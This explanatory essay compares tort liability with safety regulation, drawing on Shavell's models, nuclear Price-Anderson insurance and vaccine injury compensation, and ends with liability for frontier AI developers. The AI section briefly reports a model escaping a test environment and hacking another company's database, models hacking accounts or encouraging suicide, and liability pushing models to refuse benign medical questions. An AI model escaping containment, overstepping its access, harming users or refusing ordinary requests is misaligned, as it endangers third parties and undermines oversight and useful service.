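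A fine can still work if an agency inspects slightly more than one restaurant in five and fines those without sprinklers $10,000, because the expected fine then exceeds the $2,000 cost of sprinklers. The agency can choose how often it inspects, whereas liability applies only after a fire, which happens only 4% of the time. Limited assets therefore weaken both systems, but usually weaken liability more.

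Lawmakers can also try to fix liability itself by barring firms with few assets from a dangerous activity or making them buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds drawbacks in both. An asset requirement can keep out a small firm whose work is worth more than the risk it creates. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are and charge accordingly. If it can't, firms have less reason to prevent accidents because the insurance pays for them. The law can also hold a richer party responsible, for example by making a main contractor liable for a subcontractor's accidents.

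The state can also tax the risk. A firm with $200,000 and a 2% chance of doing $5 million of harm could not pay the damages, but it could pay a tax of $100,000, which is the expected harm. But the state has to estimate the risk in advance, whereas a court can wait to see how much harm occurs. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, therefore favours using liability fully and taxing only to make up for harm that is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

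### A model of using both

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a paper published in 1984, puts three of the four considerations into one model and leaves out administrative cost. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. An accident does harm h, which differs between firms, and only the firm knows its own h. Society wants the lowest total of care and expected harm:

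x + p(x)h

A firm takes the ideal amount of care when one more dollar spent on care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. More dangerous firms should spend more.

Suppose first that the law relies on liability alone, and that a firm must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Let y be the firm's assets and q the chance that someone sues after an accident. The firm then minimises

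x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm acts as if the harm were only q × min(h, y), so it takes too little care unless a lawsuit is certain and it can pay in full. Still, more dangerous firms take more care than safer ones, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.

An agency can require any level of care, but it knows only the distribution of harm across firms, not the harm each firm would cause, so it has to set the same standard for all of them. Its best choice is the level of care that would be ideal for a firm with average harm h, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

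In Shavell's numerical example, h is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000, and the accident probability is

p(x) = e^(−0.1x)

The ideal care is then 10 × ln(h/10), which runs from about $69 for the safest firm to $92 for the most dangerous. The average harm is $55,000, so the best standard, used alone, is $86.12. It makes the safest firm spend $17 too much and lets the most dangerous spend $6 too little.

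When the law uses both, each firm spends whichever is larger, the standard or the amount that liability makes worthwhile. Shavell calculated the best standard for three combinations of assets and chance of suit. His formulas also give the average cost per firm of care plus expected harm, which would be $94.60 if every firm took ideal care:

| Assets | Chance of suit | Cost with liability alone | Cost with a standard of $86.12 alone | Best standard alongside liability | Cost with both |
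|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $94.70 | $96.10 | $70 | $94.70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $96.20 | $96.10 | $76 | $96.00 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $99.40 | $96.10 | $86.12 | $96.10 |

Liability alone is clearly better than the standard alone when deterrence is strong and worse when it is weak. Shavell reports that liability is also better with assets of $70,000, but under his formulas the standard does better by about five cents, so the two are practically tied.

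### Why liability permits a laxer standard

The best standard is the ideal level of care for the average firm among those whose behaviour it changes. A standard used alone changes what every firm does, so the agency has to consider the whole industry. If firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, liability already makes most of them spend more than $70 on care. A $70 standard therefore affects only firms whose accidents would do about $10,000 to $12,000 of harm. The average harm for these firms is $11,000, for which the ideal spending on care is $70. Raising the standard to $86.12 would make many fairly safe firms spend too much and would do little to improve the dangerous ones, which liability already deters.

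This stops working when liability is weak. If firms have assets of $60,000 and face a 50% chance of suit, a standard of $76 would affect every firm with a potential harm below about $40,000. The average potential harm among those firms is nearly $25,000, so the best standard for them is about $78. But a standard of $78 affects firms with potential harms up to nearly $49,000, which raises the average and therefore the best standard to almost $80. Once the standard is slightly above $80, it affects every firm. The agency is then back to setting one standard for the whole industry, at $86.12, and liability adds nothing.

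The result is an example of the second-best theorem, because the right standard depends on how well the courts work. An agency that ignores lawsuits will set too strict a standard where lawsuits deter well. If a legislature later caps damages, a standard that was right before may become too lax.

Courts could make up for the chance that a firm is never sued by awarding higher damages. Under Gillette and Krier's formula, they would divide the harm by the chance of suit. If that chance is 65%, a firm that did $40,000 of harm would owe about $61,500, which restores its full incentive to take care if it has $70,000. But if the harm exceeds $45,500, the award is more than the firm owns. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, therefore separate firms that escape lawsuits from firms that cannot pay, which earlier writers had tended to treat as the same problem.

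### What using both is worth

Shavell concludes that the law should use both whenever liability deters imperfectly but not too weakly. In the example, however, the benefit of using both can be very small. When firms have assets of $80,000, adding the $70 standard to liability saves about a tenth of a cent per firm, so almost any spending on inspections would outweigh the benefit. Lawsuits cost only about six cents per firm, because there are about three accidents for every 10,000 firms and the average claim costs $200. These amounts come from an invented accident function and can't be applied to a real industry, but a lawmaker should ask how much a second system would add before paying for it.

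The model also assumes that every firm obeys the standard. Imperfect enforcement changes the conclusion that liability adds nothing when deterrence is weak, although Shavell thought it would not change the analysis in any essential way. Suppose one firm in a thousand evades the $86.12 standard and nobody can sue it. The firm has no reason to spend anything on care, and in this example spending nothing makes an accident certain. The average harm of $55,000, spread over a thousand firms, adds $55 to the cost per firm. If victims could sue, even with a 50% chance of suit and assets of $60,000, the evader would spend at least $62 on care and the extra cost would almost vanish. It is extreme to assume that an accident is certain, but weak liability can still be a valuable backup where inspectors miss some firms.

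The assumption that matters most for new technology is that firms know their own risks. Shavell relaxes it in an extension of the model that splits the harm into two parts. The first ranges from $0 to $90,000 and is known only to the firm. The second is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, is the same for every firm, and is known only to the agency. Firms expect the second part to be $10,000. If firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 when that expectation is correct. If the second part is actually $20,000, firms underestimate the danger and the best standard rises to $81. If it is $0, they already take more than enough care and the agency should set no standard.

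The extension applies where the agency's information is too technical to pass on to firms, since an agency that could share what it knew would not need the stricter standard. The extension also assumes that somebody knows each part of the risk, but nobody may know how a new reactor design or AI model can fail. Liability then loses much of the advantage it gets from firms' knowledge of their own risks, and the agency has no average on which to base a standard.

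### When firms cannot predict the court

The analysis so far assumes that firms are liable for all the harm they cause. Under the more common rule of negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Shavell says that his results would be much the same under negligence, but in his example negligence works far better. A firm that meets the court's standard owes nothing, so even a weak threat of liability can make full care worthwhile. The formulas imply that a firm will take ideal care if q × min(h, y) is more than about 37% of the harm. With assets of $80,000 or $70,000 and the chances of suit in the table, every firm would then take ideal care, so the agency could not improve on liability. Even with assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, only firms that could do more than about $81,500 of harm would take too little care.

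That requires a court that can work out the ideal care after an accident and a firm that can predict what the court will decide. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a paper published in 1990, examine what happens when the firm can't predict it. They leave out bankruptcy and missing lawsuits, so any failure comes from uncertainty about the court. If A(x) is the expected harm and R(x) is the chance that the court will find x inadequate, the firm minimises

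x + A(x)R(x)

Uncertainty about liability can lead a firm to take too little care, because the firm may escape liability even if it is careless and so bears only part of the harm that more care would prevent. But it can also lead the firm to take too much care, because spending a little more on care also makes the firm less likely to be held liable.

In Shavell's example, one firm could cause $55,000 of harm and should ideally spend $86.12 on care. If the court's standard is equally likely to fall anywhere within $5 of that figure, the firm spends about $88.50, because a few extra dollars considerably reduce its chance of being blamed. If the standard can fall anywhere within $20, an extra dollar changes that chance so little that the firm spends only about $83.90. At $10, the two effects cancel and the firm spends the ideal amount. Kolstad and colleagues expected mild uncertainty for familiar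 hazards such as car accidents, and great uncertainty for new technologies such as genetic engineering.

A minimum safety standard helps when a firm would otherwise take too little care. In the $20 case, a minimum of about $76 raises the firm's spending to the ideal $86.12. The firm now expects the court to demand between $76 and $106, so spending near the bottom of that range carries a greater risk of liability. As in Shavell's model, the best minimum is below the ideal level of care. If a firm already takes too much care, as in the $5 case, a minimum that changes its behaviour makes matters worse.

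This second argument for a low standard is less secure than Shavell's because it assumes that once the agency rules out anything below $76, the firm thinks every higher demand from the court has become more likely. Courts that would have asked for less than $76 may instead now ask for exactly $76. The firm's chance of losing at any higher level of care is then unchanged, and it still spends $83.90. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the assumption that higher demands become more likely. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later found that the argument also needed a further, mild premise.

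Other weaknesses in liability can justify using both. For example, damages cannot fully compensate someone for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence alone is then inefficient when potential victims can affect their own exposure to the danger, and that adding a safety standard may help.

### Should compliance protect a firm from lawsuits?

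Both models leave firms open to lawsuits after they have met the agency's standard. Huber wanted to end such lawsuits for public risks. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, work out when ending them would be right. They set aside the judgment-proof problem because many regulated companies are large and insured. They concentrate on products that never reach the market because their makers fear a mistaken verdict.

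In a hypothetical example, an unsafe product has a 20% chance of causing a $100 million accident, and a $6 million precaution would halve that chance. A safe product has a 10% chance, which the precaution would not change. Courts correctly identify unsafe products 60% of the time, but mistake safe products for unsafe ones 40% of the time. A maker that skips the precaution pays damages if its product causes an accident and the court considers the product unsafe. Damages must be at least $50 million to make the precaution worthwhile for the maker of an unsafe product, since 20% × 60% × $50 million is $6 million. The maker of a safe product, which rightly skips the precaution, then expects to pay 10% × 40% × $50 million, or $2 million. If it would earn only $1 million before damages, it gives up the product, even if the product is worth $30 million to society.

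This loss occurs because the maker earns less than its product is worth to society and the government cannot make up the difference with a subsidy. If private and social gains were equal, courts alone could produce the ideal result by making every firm pay for the harm it causes. A maker would then give up a product only if it did more harm than good.

An agency can examine products before they go on sale, and courts can reduce or drop damages for those it clears. This keeps more safe products on the market, but it also protects the makers of unsafe products that the agency clears by mistake, and those makers will skip precautions. Schwartzstein and Shleifer therefore support limiting liability in this way only if the agency is good enough at telling safe products from unsafe ones.

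How much protection from liability the law should give products that an agency has cleared depends on whether an unsafe product is worth having without the precaution. If an unsafe product has an expected harm of $20 million and brings society $30 million in benefits, the law should give cleared products full immunity, because even the unsafe products that the agency clears by mistake do more good than harm. If the benefits are only $18 million, the law should reduce damages enough to keep the makers of safe products in the market, but leave them high enough to drive out some of the unsafe products that the agency cleared.

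Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full immunity may suit vaccines and other medicines, while airlines should remain liable for poor maintenance even if they follow the rules. These examples are plausible, but nobody measured the benefits or error rates behind them. The US Supreme Court has treated medical devices and drugs differently, for reasons unrelated to this theory. It held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval of a medical device blocks certain lawsuits, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that approval of a drug's label does not.

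Shavell argues in the 2012 paper that complying with safety standards should not protect a firm from liability. He says agencies lack the resources to check most worthwhile precautions and leave them to the courts, so he rejects the common argument that the agency would have required any precaution worth taking. New York City's fire code, for example, required restaurants to keep open flames away from decorations but apparently did not mention hot halogen lamps. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence that a firm was careful, but a victim can rebut it.

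The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Schwartzstein and Shleifer model only one precaution, which the agency has already considered. If a drug regulator has examined a possible side effect and decided that a warning is unnecessary, there is a case for protecting the company from lawsuits over the missing warning. The case for protecting it from lawsuits over a contaminated batch is much weaker. Blanket immunity for approved products would remove the threat of damages for failing to take precautions that the agency never considered.

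## What did nuclear power and vaccines show about limiting liability?

The US Congress has shielded the nuclear and vaccine industries from most of the damages they might owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sent most claims over childhood vaccines to a programme that pays victims from a tax on vaccines. In both cases, Congress feared that companies would leave the business if they faced ordinary lawsuits.

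### The nuclear insurance pool

Insurers in the 1950s had no accident record to use in pricing reactor policies, and together they would cover only $60 million per plant. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to the Department of Energy (2021), Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because companies might otherwise withdraw from the nuclear programme, and it wanted to guarantee compensation for victims as well as limit the industry's liability. EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* puts the original limit at $560 million, with the government paying whatever private insurance did not cover up to that amount. This would have covered at most 8% of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

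In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from the other reactor owners. These payments are called retrospective premiums because an owner pays them only after an accident, which may be at somebody else's plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the current amounts:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
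|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Damage above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | No set amount |

The nuclear industry's liability is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. In return, the reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public and gives up most legal defences after a severe radioactive release, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to reactors licensed up to the end of 2065.

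The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers later settled a class action over economic losses, and the last litigation ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the primary insurance then available.

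No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. It would probably be slow, because the law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year. At that rate, collecting the full premiums would take more than six years.

### Who has a reason to prevent an accident?

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. A careless company whose only reactor failed pays $100 million, which is about 1% of the total and the same amount a careful owner pays for one reactor.

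Unlimited liability without a pool would deter accidents better but compensate victims less well. A utility with $5 billion in assets would have fifty times as much to lose, but its victims would receive only half of what they were owed. The American Nuclear Society, which supports the act, stresses that winning a lawsuit is no use if the defendant cannot pay.

Supporters also argue that the pool makes owners watch one another, since each could owe $158 million per reactor for another owner's mistake. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion in the example, which gives it a good reason to press careless owners to improve. The history supports this argument only weakly. Owners set up a peer inspection body in 1979, when the retrospective premium was $5 million per reactor and the Three Mile Island accident had not required anyone to pay it. They probably had more to fear from the new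 regulations and cancelled orders that another accident would bring.

An owner also stands to lose the plant, which is a strong reason to avoid a meltdown. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, far more than the insurers paid to the public. But the owner has much less reason to limit the harm to outsiders once a meltdown has begun. A containment building, for example, keeps radiation in after the reactor core is ruined. It mostly protects the neighbours, so the regulator has to require it.

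The act therefore relies heavily on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In Shavell's model, weaker liability calls for a stricter safety standard, but American policy is now moving towards lighter regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) describes new and proposed rules for licensing advanced reactors, which followed a 2024 law and executive orders of May 2025. *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power* (Frazin, 2026) reports that the commission has also proposed to drop the requirement that plants keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" and to rely on fixed dose limits. Proponents say the principle was subjective and led to excessive precautions. That proposal mainly concerns everyday exposure, so the licensing rules matter more for the large accidents that the cap covers. If the new rules are too lax,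 the threat of lawsuits will do little to make up for it.

Small reactors, those below 100 megawatts, get more generous terms and pay no retrospective premiums. Their owners must buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays any further damages up to the liability cap of $560 million. The cap is the same as in 1957, although prices have risen more than elevenfold since then. Several planned designs, including those of X-energy and Oklo, are below the 100-megawatt threshold. A small reactor holds less radioactive material, which may justify a lower cap, but owners outside the pool have no financial reason to watch one another. The commission has been studying whether to require more cover.

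At the government's own nuclear sites, the Department of Energy can cover its contractors' entire liability. To deter unsafe conduct, it relies instead on fines for safety violations and criminal penalties for employees and directors who knowingly break the rules. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) recommends keeping this indemnity.

### How big is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not pay for damage above it. Its yearly value for one reactor is roughly the yearly chance of an accident that exceeds the cap, multiplied by the damage above the cap. If a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage, $83.7 billion of it above the cap, the subsidy is worth about $837,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth about $8.4 million.

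The higher chance is close to the world's record of two accidents on this scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. Neither plant is a good guide to a typical American one. Even a subsidy of $8.4 million would come to only about $1 per megawatt-hour, because a large reactor generates about 8 million megawatt-hours a year.

Published estimates of the subsidy vary just as much. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. All of these estimates depend on guesses about accidents that have hardly ever happened.

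The subsidy may be small on average and still matter to investors, who dislike even a slight chance of ruin. nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reposts a *Financial Times* report, describes how Japan agreed to help pay for small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but the deal stalled because its lenders feared liability for an American meltdown. US officials had given them only a verbal promise that they would owe nothing.

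### Fukushima had no cap

Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable without limit, whether or not it was careless. In 2011 it required the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to hold insurance or other security of only ¥120 billion, about $1.5 billion, for its Fukushima Daiichi plant. After a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors there, damages to the public exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. TEPCO could not pay, so the government financed the compensation through a new public body and took control of the company in 2012. The government also made other nuclear operators contribute, which created something like the American pool, but only after the accident.

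The Congressional Research Service calculated that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about damages above that. Victims in both countries would depend on the government for much of their compensation.

Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough either. In 2008 the company estimated internally that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, far above its defences, but managers put off acting on the estimate. This fits the judgment-proof problem, since a company gains little from avoiding damages it could never pay. It does not prove that caps are harmless, because TEPCO might have taken even less care under one.

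### Why vaccine makers were leaving

In the early 1980s, more and more American parents sued the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. They blamed its whooping cough component for seizures and brain damage. The Supreme Court recounts in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the makers faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. A dose had cost well under a dollar a few years earlier, but by 1986 Lederle was charging $11.40, of which about $8 was for liability.

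Many of these claims were probably mistaken. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients with brain damage that families or doctors had blamed on the vaccine, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Mistaken lawsuits make a vaccine more expensive without making it safer. Vaccination also protects people who never buy the vaccine, so the maker earns less than the vaccine is worth to society. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for limiting liability applies to products like this.

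### Compensation without proof of fault

Under the 1986 act, anyone seeking more than $1,000 for an injury from a covered vaccine must first file a petition against the US health secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains the procedure. One of eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides the case. If the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the petitioner must present a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

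Successful petitioners can recover medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The estate of someone who died receives $250,000. Congress has never raised these amounts, and inflation has cut their value by about two thirds. The money comes from a vaccine tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, according to HRSA (2025), the federal agency that runs the programme. A dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine therefore carries a tax of $2.25.

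A petitioner can reject the programme's decision and sue the maker. But the act generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects, and *Bruesewitz* held that this rules out any claim that the maker should have designed a safer vaccine.

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) counts 30,096 petitions up to 1 August 2026. The programme had found 13,310 of them compensable, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.6 billion. The high number of dismissals is misleading, because more than 4,300 came in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, after the special masters rejected test cases that blamed vaccines for autism. Of the decided petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, 74% led to compensation. HRSA puts these awards at about one per million doses, but its own figures of 11,050 awards and 5.65 billion doses give nearly two.

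These awards do not measure how often vaccines cause harm. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, and some injured people never file a claim.

The programme spends less on lawyers per dollar of compensation than ordinary lawsuits do. In fiscal year 2025 it paid petitioners $142.9 million and spent $63.8 million on lawyers' fees and costs, or about 45 cents per dollar of compensation. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more for the liability system, though the 45 cents leaves out the salaries of special masters, government lawyers and medical reviewers.

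Petitioners still wait an average of two to three years for a decision. More than 3,400 cases were pending in September 2025, and the backlog was not shrinking because the special masters were closing about as many cases as people filed. The programme also serves different people from those Congress had in mind. Adults filed about 94% of petitions between June 2024 and November 2025 (Pearlman, 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). Flu vaccines account for 62% of all petitions the programme has found compensable.

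People who say a COVID-19 vaccine injured them must use a separate federal programme, which covers emergency medical products and has no special masters. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that the programme had decided 8,004 claims by June 2026 and paid 90. Some claims failed for lack of medical records, and many may have had no merit. But the contrast with the older programme shows that a liability shield does not guarantee that many claimants get paid.

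### What replaced the threat of lawsuits

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has argued that the 1986 programme removes makers' incentive to make vaccines safe, according to Axios' *RFK Jr. targets vaccine makers' federal liability protections* (2025). Kennedy has also promoted the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism, but the argument about incentives deserves an answer. The tax does not depend on a vaccine's safety record, so a maker that halved its vaccine's side effects would pay the same tax as before. Flu and rotavirus vaccines both carry a tax of 75 cents, although HRSA's data on petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 show about 3.1 awards per million doses for flu and 0.4 for rotavirus. MMR, with about 1.2 awards per million, carries three times that tax. Many of the flu awards, however, are for shoulder injuries from badly placed injections, which no change to the vaccine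 would prevent.

Safety now depends mainly on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves vaccines, and on a national system for reporting suspected side effects, which grew out of the 1986 act. The system helped to catch a problem in 1999, when 15 reports of bowel obstruction in babies given RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine, led health officials to suspend its use. The maker withdrew it little more than a year after approval. The United States also switched in the 1990s to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects. Vaccines can therefore become safer under the liability shield, although the lawsuits of the 1980s may have encouraged work on the newer whooping cough vaccine.

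Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her *Bruesewitz* dissent that the FDA checks that a vaccine is safe and effective, but nobody requires its manufacturer to adopt a better design that becomes available later. Lawsuits over design could have put some pressure on manufacturers to do so.

### Attempts to change the vaccine programme

Kennedy promised an overhaul in mid-2025. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending six vaccines for all children (Congressional Research Service, *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*, 2026). A federal court suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed in April. Kennedy has said that doctors who depart from the CDC's recommendations lose their protection from lawsuits, but by May the health department had not changed the injury table. Changing the table requires a formal rule, which opponents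 can challenge in court.

KFF Health News' *Inside the High-Stakes Battle Over Vaccine Injury Compensation* reports that Kennedy has also floated adding autism to the table. The Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr.'s vaccine crusade put critical program and public health in danger*, an opinion piece against Kennedy's plans, quotes the legal scholar Peter Grossi's estimate that a single year's most serious autism cases would cost the fund more than $30 billion, over 100 times its annual revenue. Even if this estimate is several times too high, the fund could not pay, and vaccine makers might then face the lawsuits that the programme was supposed to replace.

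A bill from Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee, the U.S. Senate's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2026), would end the liability shield directly by letting injured people sue vaccine makers in the ordinary courts. Some of the lawyers who represent injured people are unenthusiastic. One of them, Christina Ciampolillo, told Bloomberg Government, in *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy Moves*, that the few clients who have brought civil claims have had little success, and that losing the programme would limit their rights.

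In October 2026 the health department announced a clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to Alvarado (2026), *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*. Better monitoring would strengthen the system that replaced lawsuits. Paying doctors for reports may also produce more false alarms, so the value of the payments depends on how carefully officials investigate the reports.

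### Would the companies have left?

Nobody can fully test the prediction Congress acted on, because every large American power reactor operates under Price-Anderson and every maker of a covered vaccine has the liability shield. Foreign experience casts some doubt on the nuclear prediction. Japan had 54 reactors in 2011 under unlimited liability, and Germany abolished its liability cap in 1985 without driving reactor operators out of business. But both countries placed liability on the operator alone, which protected suppliers, and investors may have expected the state to help pay for a disaster.

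The evidence is stronger for vaccines, since two of the three DTP makers had left the market and the price had risen sharply before liability was limited. But lawsuits were not the only threat to supply, as most routine childhood vaccines ran short in 2001 and 2002, when the liability protection had been in place for over a decade.

The effect on safety is harder to judge. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show whether American owners would have been more careful without a cap on liability. Vaccine injuries are more common, but the reporting system began only after manufacturers were protected from liability, so the figures from before and after are not comparable.

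## Can liability and insurance restrain frontier AI developers?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no liability cap like the nuclear industry's and no compensation fund like the one for vaccines. If their models hurt someone in the United States, tort law applies, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. Tort law varies by state, but the general rule is negligence, which requires a company to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property.

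*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes several ways a developer could break this rule. The developer could let a computer worm escape from a test, release a model that hacks into bank accounts when a user innocently asks it to make money, or leave out safeguards that would have stopped a criminal from using the model to write malware. Courts in some states may reject claims of the last kind, since states already disagree about whether gun makers should be liable for mass shootings.

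### Negligence or strict liability?

Many legal scholars want strict liability for AI, which would make a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law already applies this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and argues that the law should treat frontier AI in much the same way.

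*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence only pushes developers to adopt well-established safety practices, while nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Strict liability makes a developer pay for accidents even if it took reasonable care, so it gains by finding better methods. It also spares courts from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. Kevin Frazier thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because the norms of AI are still forming, a view that *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) disputes. Unsettled norms are a bigger problem for negligence, which depends on them, than for strict liability.

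*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, defends negligence liability, mainly because developers earn only part of what their models are worth to society. Suppose a medical chatbot brings $50 million a year in benefits and does $10 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent, while its developer makes a $5 million profit. Strict liability would turn that profit into a $5 million loss, so the developer would withdraw the chatbot and society would lose a net $40 million a year. Under negligence, the developer would not be liable for this harm and would keep the chatbot on sale. This is the same second-best argument as the one for protecting vaccine makers.

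Weil would solve this with subsidies for useful kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change how a developer handles a particular request. If a user asks about the safe dose of a common medicine, and the developer must pay whenever someone misuses the answer, the developer's safest policy is to have the model refuse. A subsidy for each useful answer would fix this, but no legislature is likely to design one.

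This seems right for everyday uses, where the benefits to third parties are large and the harms fairly small, but it is less convincing for a model that can design a new pathogen. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, therefore limits strict liability to catastrophes. Strict liability would apply only if the AI model took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and the event killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

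### Victims who can't prove carelessness

Negligence is hard to prove because the evidence of carelessness is usually inside the company. Ramakrishnan would borrow a rule from the law on defective products. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, or tells a psychotic man that his mother really is plotting to kill him, the malfunction itself would be enough to get the case to a jury. The person suing would not need an expert witness to explain what the developer did wrong. Courts could recognise a malfunction by asking whether the behaviour would have been a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human had done it. A bolder version of the rule would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

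He would also extend negligence to some purely financial and emotional harms, which it seldom covers. Under current law, a customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent may have no claim against a careless developer.

Treating models as products instead would make some claims easier to win. But product law mostly covers things that a company sells or distributes, and a model can do damage before anyone sells it. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. Negligence can apply whether or not anyone has sold the model.

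Weil also objects that a developer might take every known precaution and still release a model whose dangers nobody can predict. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing it could itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no AI company that had argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to foresee, which would be a risky argument to put to a jury.

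### Harms larger than the company

The choice of rule matters most when a developer can't pay for the damage. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of harm. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Its cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to a strictly liable developer |
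|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one because it can lose only $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better because a careful developer may owe nothing. Shavell's model also implied this advantage.

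Raising the standard of care makes a developer more careful only up to a point. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will adopt it, because spending $50 million and escaping liability is cheaper than the basic programme's expected cost of $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million, so it will choose the basic programme instead. No rule about damages alone could make the comprehensive programme worthwhile for this developer, because even doing nothing costs it only $100 million on average.

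The Future of Life Institute's bill therefore works best for a middle range of damages. A developer worth $100 billion would take a possible $2 billion judgment seriously, but the bill would add little to its incentive to avoid a $1 trillion one.

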